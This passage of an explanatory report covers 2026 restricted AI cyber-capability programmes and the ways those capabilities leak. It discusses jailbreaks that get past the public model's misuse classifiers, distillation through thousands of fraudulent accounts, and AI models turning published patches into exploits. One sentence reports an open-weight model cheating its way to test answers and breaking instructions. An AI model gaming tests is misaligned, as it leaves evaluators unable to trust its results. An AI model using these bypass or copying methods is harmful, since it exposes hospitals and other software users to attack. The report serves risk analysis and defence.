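# Leaks of restricted dangerous AI capabilities and the risk to everyone outside the group

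## Restricted AI capabilities and who is left outside

A restricted AI capability is something an AI system can do that its developer offers only to selected users because it could cause serious harm. Since the spring of 2026, the main example has been the ability to find security flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Two American companies, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), keep their strongest versions of this ability for vetted organisations and people. Everyone else depends on the ability staying within that group, at least until the vulnerable software is fixed.

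Most of the world's servers run on Linux, and a hospital's servers probably do too. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an unreleased model named Claude Mythos Preview had by April 2026 found several flaws in the core of Linux and chained them together so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of a machine. The hospital could not run the model on its own systems, so it had to wait for the maintainers of Linux to write a fix, which they did before Anthropic announced the flaws, and then install it. If a criminal group had obtained the model first, it could have searched the hospital's software for similar flaws, and the hospital would have had no comparable tool.

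### Members, outsiders and the software they share

A member is an organisation or person the developer has authorised to use a restricted capability. Everyone else is an outsider. Some outsiders need protection, such as a hospital, the patients whose records it stores, or a town's water utility. Others would attack, such as criminal gangs and hostile intelligence services. A few fit both descriptions. For example, a foreign government may run hospitals and also employ hackers. A restriction withholds the capability from all of them.

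A would-be attacker outside the group can get a restricted capability through a leak or through replication. In a leak, the capability, or something made with it, reaches an outsider from the developer or a member without authorisation. For example, someone might steal a copy of the model or a list of flaws it has found. In replication, the outsider develops an equivalent capability or uses another developer's model, and takes nothing from the group.

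A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore sell hosted access, in which the model stays on the provider's computers and users send requests to it. The provider can monitor this use and cut it off. Anthropic by default keeps 30 days of traffic from its Mythos models for safety monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot monitor or cut off use of the downloaded copies.

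A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that takes advantage of it. A patch is a change that removes the flaw, and it protects a machine only once someone has installed it. A zero-day is a flaw for which no fix exists yet, though Anthropic uses the word slightly differently, for flaws that the software's developers do not know about. A flaw that has been reported to the developers but not yet repaired fits only the first definition. Attackers can still use such flaws, so a list of them is worth stealing.

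A developer cannot simply remove the dangerous part of the tool, because attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The person typing it may want to repair the code or to break into a system that runs it. Security teams even write exploits routinely, to confirm that a flaw is real and to test whether their protections hold.

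Biology has the same problem. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies. The models outperformed specialised protein models, and Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design dangerous viruses.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company later put the initial group at roughly 50. It promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. (Bloomberg News reported two weeks later that a few unauthorised people had been using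 the model since the day of the announcement.)

At launch, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

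On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors the first group had represented poorly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access.

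Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also explains that the company chose members whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule favours the companies that write a hospital's software over the hospital itself. That is sensible when places are limited, because one repair by a supplier can protect thousands of customers. But the customers still have to install the repair, and software that no member maintains gets no attention from members. Anthropic had admitted about 200 members, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

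A week later the company split the product in two, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers, which are additional AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no such switch.

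Anyone can buy a product that contains the restricted capability behind a filter. Before the release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the filter on nearly any request) and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic withdrew both models after a US export-control directive on 12 June and had restored them by 1 July.

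The line between the public and the restricted product has moved since then. In September Anthropic released versions 5.1 and loosened Fable's filter. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, the company expected some users to see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Then on 6 October it replaced its invitation-based arrangement with a programme to which security professionals can apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

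| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attack tests | Exploit development, penetration testing | Up to 75 |
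| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The highest-severity techniques | Up to 25 |

Glasswing members move to the third tier, where Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new applicant. The first tier is much easier to enter. An individual needs a paid account, a government photo ID and perhaps a selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

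In November 2026, Anthropic still offered Fable 5.2 to everyone, with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and restricted Mythos 5.2 to approved applicants (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) described Mythos as limited to authorised organisations, but the programme's rules also allow individual members. The restricted capability has kept growing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery (CVE numbers identify publicly catalogued flaws), up from 78.3% for version 5.1.

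As an operator of critical infrastructure, the hospital may now apply for Defense Access. A large hospital group with its own security team could probably qualify, but a small hospital with no security staff would have little to support its application. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login methods and bars long-lived access keys.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic said that the fastest way to reach the people defending hospitals and utilities was to build Mythos into security products they already use. Customers would receive suggested patches or alerts but could not direct the model. A hospital with such a product would be better protected, though still outside the group with direct access.

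Other outsiders cannot join however good their security is. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds on which the company may turn an organisation down, including that somebody could compel it to hand over its access and that it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

### OpenAI's trusted access and the Astra decision

On 5 February 2026, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave security professionals who verified their identity fewer restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Glasswing had about 50 members that month. "Restricted" access can therefore involve groups of very different sizes,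 and a group of thousands has many more possible sources of a leak.

New models followed every few months, each with fewer refusals for approved users than the public version. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August that OpenAI had divided its security programme, by then named Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers.

The sharpest restriction came on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a forthcoming model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. A model meets the threshold if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such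 targets from a general instruction.

OpenAI's evidence included an assessment in which Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer after the browser opened a file. In another test, which used recently disclosed flaws, the model found and used two zero-days without being asked.

OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but reserved its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, first for a small group of testers and later for members of Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check whether their software suppliers are in the group. Also on 3 September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for the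 people who protect essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). It released its latest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

### The promised head start, and doubts about the first model

Both companies justify restriction as a head start that lets members protect systems before attackers have an equivalent capability. Anthropic has described Glasswing as giving defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws. But in June it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI similarly said in February that capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available from different providers.

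This reasoning fits software better than biology. A software company that learns of a flaw can send a patch to millions of machines, sometimes within days, but vaccines against a new virus take much longer to develop and distribute. A period of restricted access may still give researchers time to prepare countermeasures, but it does not let them remove the body's vulnerability to the virus.

AI companies can also make money from selective access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), restriction lets the companies keep hacking abilities in trusted hands while still selling them, and organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The danger can still be real, but the commercial motive is a reason to look closely at how the companies describe it, since customers may be more willing to pay for a model that sounds too dangerous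 to release.

One security researcher examined Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview's attacks on the Firefox browser and found the headline result narrower than it seemed. The model had achieved full control in 72.4% of attempts, but nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws, and without them the rate fell below 5%. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had originally found those flaws. The target was also an imitation of Firefox with some of its protections removed. In a separate test, all eight openly available models identified one of the flaws that Anthropic had advertised, including a very small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure use). Another researcher, Patrick Garrity, found that Mythos rated about 90% of its discoveries as high in severity, while the software's maintainers put the share closer to 60%.

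Mythos Preview was probably a real advance whose size the launch overstated. If cheap public models could already do the same work, the restriction withheld little from attackers and a leak would have done outsiders little harm, but the evidence doesn't establish that they could. Recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, so the test with small models is strongest as evidence if they had to do the searching themselves. Mozilla said within weeks that it had used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The UK AI Security Institute also ranked the model first in a simulated network attack, ahead of Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models.

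The doubts apply to a model from April, and both companies now restrict stronger ones. Three questions remain for the hospital, whether or not it has applied to join. How likely is such a capability to leak? Who would a leak hurt, given that attackers may soon build the same capability anyway? And what can developers, members and outsiders do beforehand to prevent a leak or limit the damage?

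## What can get out, and whether it can be called back

Five things can leak from a group that holds a restricted capability: access to the hosted model, the model's weights, part of the model's ability (through distillation), the flaws and exploits found with it, and the knowledge that such a model can be built. They differ most in whether anyone can undo the leak, since a developer can close a stolen account but cannot make a thief delete a copied file.

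| What escapes | Who could leak it | What the recipient can do | Would the developer notice? | Can anyone revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Members' staff, suppliers, the victim of a stolen login | Use the model until someone closes the account | Often, but sometimes after weeks | Yes |
| Weights | The developer's staff or computing providers, or an intruder | Run the model unwatched and retrain it to stop refusing | Perhaps during the copying, not afterwards | No |
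| Part of the ability | Any user who collects answers in bulk | Train another model in some of the same skills | Often, but after much of the copying | Only further collection |
| Findings | Members, the developer, maintainers who receive flaw reports | Attack unpatched machines without using the model | Rarely | Only by patching |
| Knowledge that it is possible | Anyone who has seen the results | Decide to build an equivalent | Only if the news becomes public | No |

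### Access to the hosted model

The best-documented leak of a restricted capability is the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from launch day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen. The users were a handful of people in a private online forum. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one of them was an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access two weeks later. The group had reportedly carried out no attacks, and Reuters (2026) added that it had not used the model for cybersecurity at all.

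Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". In a statement to PYMNTS on 22 April, reported in *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, it added that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its suppliers or of any effect on its own systems. VKTR noted at the time that the company had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off the group's access.

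If Bloomberg's account is right, outsiders escaped harm because of these users' intentions. Anthropic could monitor requests, but this did not end the access during those two weeks. Requests that arrive through an approved supplier look much like legitimate work, so a developer may hold a full record of a leak without recognising it. Ordinary Claude models have had the same problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole an API key (a code that lets a program send requests to a model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

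David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could reach Mythos, China already had. That is a guess about what a better-funded group could do, and there is little public evidence for it. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person who said the June export order stemmed partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was or how it had got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the order. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly confirmed the access.

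Reports of resold access give stronger evidence that the trade exists than of what buyers receive. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude. Anthropic bans use of its products in China. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the same trade in Claude and ChatGPT, with sellers advertising openly.

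None of this reporting establishes that a reseller could supply Mythos. Someone who resells an ordinary account can offer only what the public can buy, which since June has included Fable with its filters. To sell the restricted version, a reseller would need a member's login. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* covered an audit of 17 resale services that found a widespread practice of supplying models other than the one advertised, so an advertisement for Mythos would be poor evidence of a leak.

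A developer can withdraw hosted access quickly once it decides to. Anthropic had shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer by the day after the export order of 12 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A developer can also cut off some users and not others. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA lost its access.

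A developer that knows which account is leaking can close that account and leave the rest open. If it doesn't know, it may have to cut off defenders as well. In either case, the user keeps whatever the model has already produced. An intruder who lost access on 12 June would still have known about every flaw found before then.

### The weights

Glasswing members have only hosted access, so they don't have the model's weights. Only the developer, a company that runs the model for the developer, or someone who breaks into either could leak them. The recipient could then run the model without monitoring and, with some further training, stop it from refusing requests.

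Running a stolen copy would still take a lot of hardware. Industry estimates reported by the Financial Times put Mythos at about 8 trillion weights (also called parameters). If each weight takes up one byte, the file is 8 terabytes, and just holding it would take about 28 chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. Few criminals own such a cluster, though a gang might rent one, and a hostile intelligence service would have little trouble getting one. Stolen weights would therefore help states and rich groups most at first. The size of the file also gives the developer some chance of spotting the copying while it happens, but once the copy is made, the developer can't monitor its use or switch it off.

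By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The suspicion Albergotti reported was about use of Mythos, not possession of a copy.

Weights of less capable models have leaked, and in two well-known cases someone the developer had trusted with them was the source. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later a copy was circulating on a public forum. Meta sent takedown notices, but people had already downloaded the model. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Both developers had given the model files to people outside the company, which Anthropic does not do with Mythos members.

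The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring. A spy who copies a model's weights has good reason to keep quiet, and the victim may not know about the theft or may prefer not to disclose it. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI had told its employees about the intrusion, but the public learned of it more than a year after it happened.

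### Part of the ability, through distillation

To distil a model, a company sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company needs a reasonably good model to begin with, and it copies only the skills that its questions draw out. But it doesn't have to break into the developer's computers, because ordinary paid accounts are enough if it can open many of them.

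Anthropic made its largest allegation of this kind in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, and its AI laboratory Qwen of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). The alleged campaign targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, which involves planning and carrying out long tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

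The alleged campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class. So the accounts were almost certainly using weaker public models, unless some belonged to Glasswing members, which nobody has alleged. Anthropic argued that distillation would still help China reach Mythos Preview's abilities sooner. That is plausible, because Mythos is a general-purpose model and finding software flaws uses the same coding skill that the campaign allegedly targeted. It is much harder to say how much time distillation saved.

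The allegation also comes from an interested party. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, and it wrote to the senators ahead of a hearing, while it was seeking government help against distillation. The precise counts suggest that it worked from account records, but outsiders cannot inspect those records.

A developer might be slow to react partly because each account's activity looks ordinary. These accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. The developer can detect the campaign only from the pattern across accounts. Anthropic has found such patterns before. In February it accused three other Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Fortune (2026) reported. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic used data attached to the requests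 to trace accounts to specific researchers, according to TechInformed. By then DeepSeek had already collected more than 150,000 exchanges, and MiniMax more than 13 million.

In September Anthropic also alleged that Chinese laboratories had passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026) reported that this had exposed sensitive military and government data. If so, customers who thought they were using a Chinese model had been sending sensitive information to an American company.

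Anthropic's September review of misuse includes a case closer to the restricted models. The review covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, most of which involved older or smaller models. The exception was one case of illicit distillation that used a Fable or Mythos-class model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on those models in the period, although it may have missed some. If the distillers used Fable, its filter should have sent flagged questions about hacking to a weaker model, so they would have copied mostly general skills.

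Closing the accounts stops the collection of more answers, but the copier keeps those it has saved and any model trained on them. If the copier then publishes that model's weights, as Alibaba has done with many Qwen models, anyone can download the model, along with whatever skills it gained.

Legal remedies are weak so far. US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026). Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice at all. Anthropic's experience gives that view some support, since the company described a larger campaign four months after it exposed the February ones.

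### Flaws and exploits found with the model

A finding may be no more than a page of text and a few lines of code. Whoever gets it can attack any machine that runs the unpatched program, without needing the model or a rack of chips. More people also handle a finding than handle the weights. A bank's security team might find a flaw with Mythos and send it to the maintainers of the affected software, who might share it with the companies that distribute that software. Any of them could leak it. The AI developer would see the request that produced the finding but not the email that leaked it.

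The most instructive leak of this kind involved exploits written by people rather than AI. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Its former general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he took at least eight components of restricted exploits over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that openly sells to customers including the Russian government. The contracts promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

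Williams's conviction did not disable the exploits. Trenchant could cancel his login, and the government could pursue the broker, but a copy would still work against every machine that had the flaw. The only way to make it useless was to fix the software, which meant telling the manufacturer about the flaw, waiting for a patch and then waiting for people to install it. A hospital that put off the update for six months would be exposed throughout that time, even if the leak was discovered quickly.

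The contracts also included regular payments for follow-on support. Buyers pay for support because routine changes to a program can break an exploit even when nobody is trying to fix the underlying flaw. A leaked finding may therefore lose value over time. But an attacker with a capable model could presumably repair a broken exploit without the seller's help, so outsiders can't rely on that loss of value to protect them.

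Trenchant had a motive to keep flaws open, since a patch destroys a tool that its customers have paid for. Glasswing members are supposed to want flaws fixed. When one of their findings leaks, they can report the flaw at once if they haven't already, and the maintainers can fix it ahead of others. A leak from a defensive programme is therefore easier to repair than one from an exploit company, provided somebody notices it. But the backlog of undisclosed flaws gives a thief plenty to choose from. Some findings also have no quick repair, such as the encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding or, in biology, a design for a dangerous virus.

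### The knowledge that something is possible

The public learned of Claude Mythos on 26 March, twelve days before Project Glasswing launched. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left draft blog posts in a publicly searchable data store. The drafts described a model larger than any the company had sold and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". They also set out the plan to give defenders early access.

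This is the best confirmed of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic acknowledged the model and the mistake, which it blamed on human error. The store held close to 3,000 unpublished items (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Anthropic said the items did not involve its AI systems, core infrastructure, customer data or security architecture. Nobody could use the drafts to run Mythos or attack anything.

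Anthropic secured the store after Fortune told it about the problem, but outside researchers had already read the drafts, and the news could not be withdrawn. Training a larger model is expensive and may disappoint. The drafts were evidence that at least one company had done it and got a large improvement in hacking ability, which would have given a hesitating competitor more reason to go ahead. The effect was probably small here, since Anthropic itself published far more detail on 7 April. Such a leak would matter more if the developer had meant to keep the result secret for a year.

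### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose an employee of a member bank, with full permission to use Mythos, uses it to break into a competitor. This is misuse and not a leak, because no outsider has obtained the capability. The competitor is harmed either way, but the remedy for misuse is simpler because the developer knows whose account it is and can close it. If the employee instead sells the exploit to a gang, that is a leak. Williams leaked Trenchant's exploits in this way, since he was entitled to handle them but passed them to someone who was not. A colleague who borrows the employee's login without approval also counts as an outsider, even though both work for a member.

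A jailbreak of the public version is harder to classify, but it is best treated as a leak of hosted access. Fable is Mythos behind a filter, so a customer who gets past the filter may reach abilities that Anthropic reserves for members. If that happens, a restricted capability has reached an outsider through a legitimate account used illegitimately.

In June, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government had been warned that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. He alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to fix it. A person close to the White House told Albergotti that the warning had come from Amazon. Testers had found no universal jailbreak before the release, but this is compatible with the warning, since a method that works on only a few kinds of request can still be dangerous. A jailbreak can spread to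 thousands of people as easily as any other text, but unlike stolen weights, it stops working for all of them once the developer repairs the filter.

A rival that learns only of the result and then builds its own model has replicated the capability, even if the news came from a careless leak like the one in March. It has taken neither the capability nor anything made with it. If the rival trains its model on millions of answers from fraudulent accounts, part of the capability has leaked. A stolen training method falls between replication and a leak. The thief has taken something valuable but still has to pay for the chips and do the training. It makes sense to group this with leaks, because better security could have prevented it.

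Most real cases will involve both copying and independent work. If Alibaba releases a model that can match Mythos Preview, its own engineers will have done much of the work, and they may also have used copied answers. The harm from the copying would then be the time it saved, which depends on how soon Alibaba would have built such a model without it.

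## How soon others build the same capability without a leak

A group that never leaks still loses its lead once someone outside it builds an equivalent model. The first serious rival to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, arrived the same month, April 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, listed both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had observed. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, noted the argument that the two performed about equally in several cybersecurity tests.

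GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's computers behind safeguards, so attackers did not gain an unguarded equivalent. The date an open-weight model catches up matters more to most outsiders, because no provider controls how such a model is used. Members may still have a better model by then, but a stronger Mythos does little for a hospital if a criminal gang can break into its network with a free model.

### A substitute for which task?

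*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical analysis of AI release policies, measures the time until an outsider can first use an "adequate substitute" for a given capability. The definition has to specify the task, because a model can match Mythos at finding flaws and still be unable to carry out a whole intrusion.

GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August, shows how large the difference can be. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported the developer's own figures. On CyberGym, which tests how well a model detects flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. By these figures, GLM-5.3 was already an adequate substitute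 for Mythos 5 in finding flaws, but not in producing finished browser exploits.

Some attackers need even less. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks that could steal saved passwords. It did not have to search the whole browser, because a published fix shows roughly where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 is therefore an adequate substitute for Mythos for a gang that wants to attack people after a fix is published but before it reaches them, however the two models compare on harder work.

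Test scores can also overstate what a model can do. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 had some success with multi-stage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, but broke instructions in separate tests. A model that reaches an answer by cheating may not succeed against a real target.

### How far behind open-weight models are

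AISI estimated in July that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI measured the gap by finding the closed model with the most similar results and counting the months between the two release dates.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that usually need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier in February. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in its own assessment.

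The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. One range, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, so the gap was nearly seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. When a model stalls, it is also unclear whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

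The open-weight models were cheaper. One attempt at a range, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. But V4-Pro was also less capable, and did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it came out. Commey points out that these figures cover only use of the model, not the attacker's labour or the cost of gaining access to a target.

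The estimate has other limits. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tests, so it probably understated their best performance slightly. Its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It published no breakdown by model for 2025, so the narrowing of the gap is harder to check than the July figure. AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

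By December, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had performed about as well as the restricted Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither model finished the hardest range (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first range had real-time antivirus software on every machine and puts the cost at about $42 per successful run. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July.

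Other measures give somewhat different results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many cybersecurity tests.

| Open-weight model | Where it matched closed models | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Short tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Cyber ranges (AISI) | Nearly 7 months |
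| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | Index of cybersecurity tests (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Three new cyber ranges (AISI) | 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

Estimates of the gap in general ability range from four to about eight months. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks. Chip controls and measures against distillation might lengthen the gap.

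The gap may be similar in biology. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biological and cybersecurity tasks, according to an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI that The Next Web described in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that could be used for good or harm. But someone trying to make a dangerous virus needs materials and laboratory skill as well as a model that answers such questions well, so a gap between models is a worse guide to when attackers could act in biology than in software.

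### Kimi K3 and the difference between downloadable and usable

A release date shows when people can download a model, but some of them won't be able to run it. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, offered hosted access at once and published the weights eleven days later. Anyone could then download them, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes, far too large for an ordinary laptop to run. Six chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each could just about hold it, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together, according to Commey.

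Hospitals and criminals without such a cluster can rent the model instead. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were already offering K3 through one marketplace, mostly at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). A customer who loses an account with one provider can try another, and a group with more money can rent chips and run its own copy.

K3 was a weaker substitute for Mythos than its successor. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it produced no full exploits in the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, while the best models produced about 20. In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can try ten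 times. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage scenarios, but that it had no verified successes in open-ended searches for flaws in real software.

Three months later, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. For anyone who could rent or run these models, the missing abilities arrived quickly.

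### Eight models and one flaw

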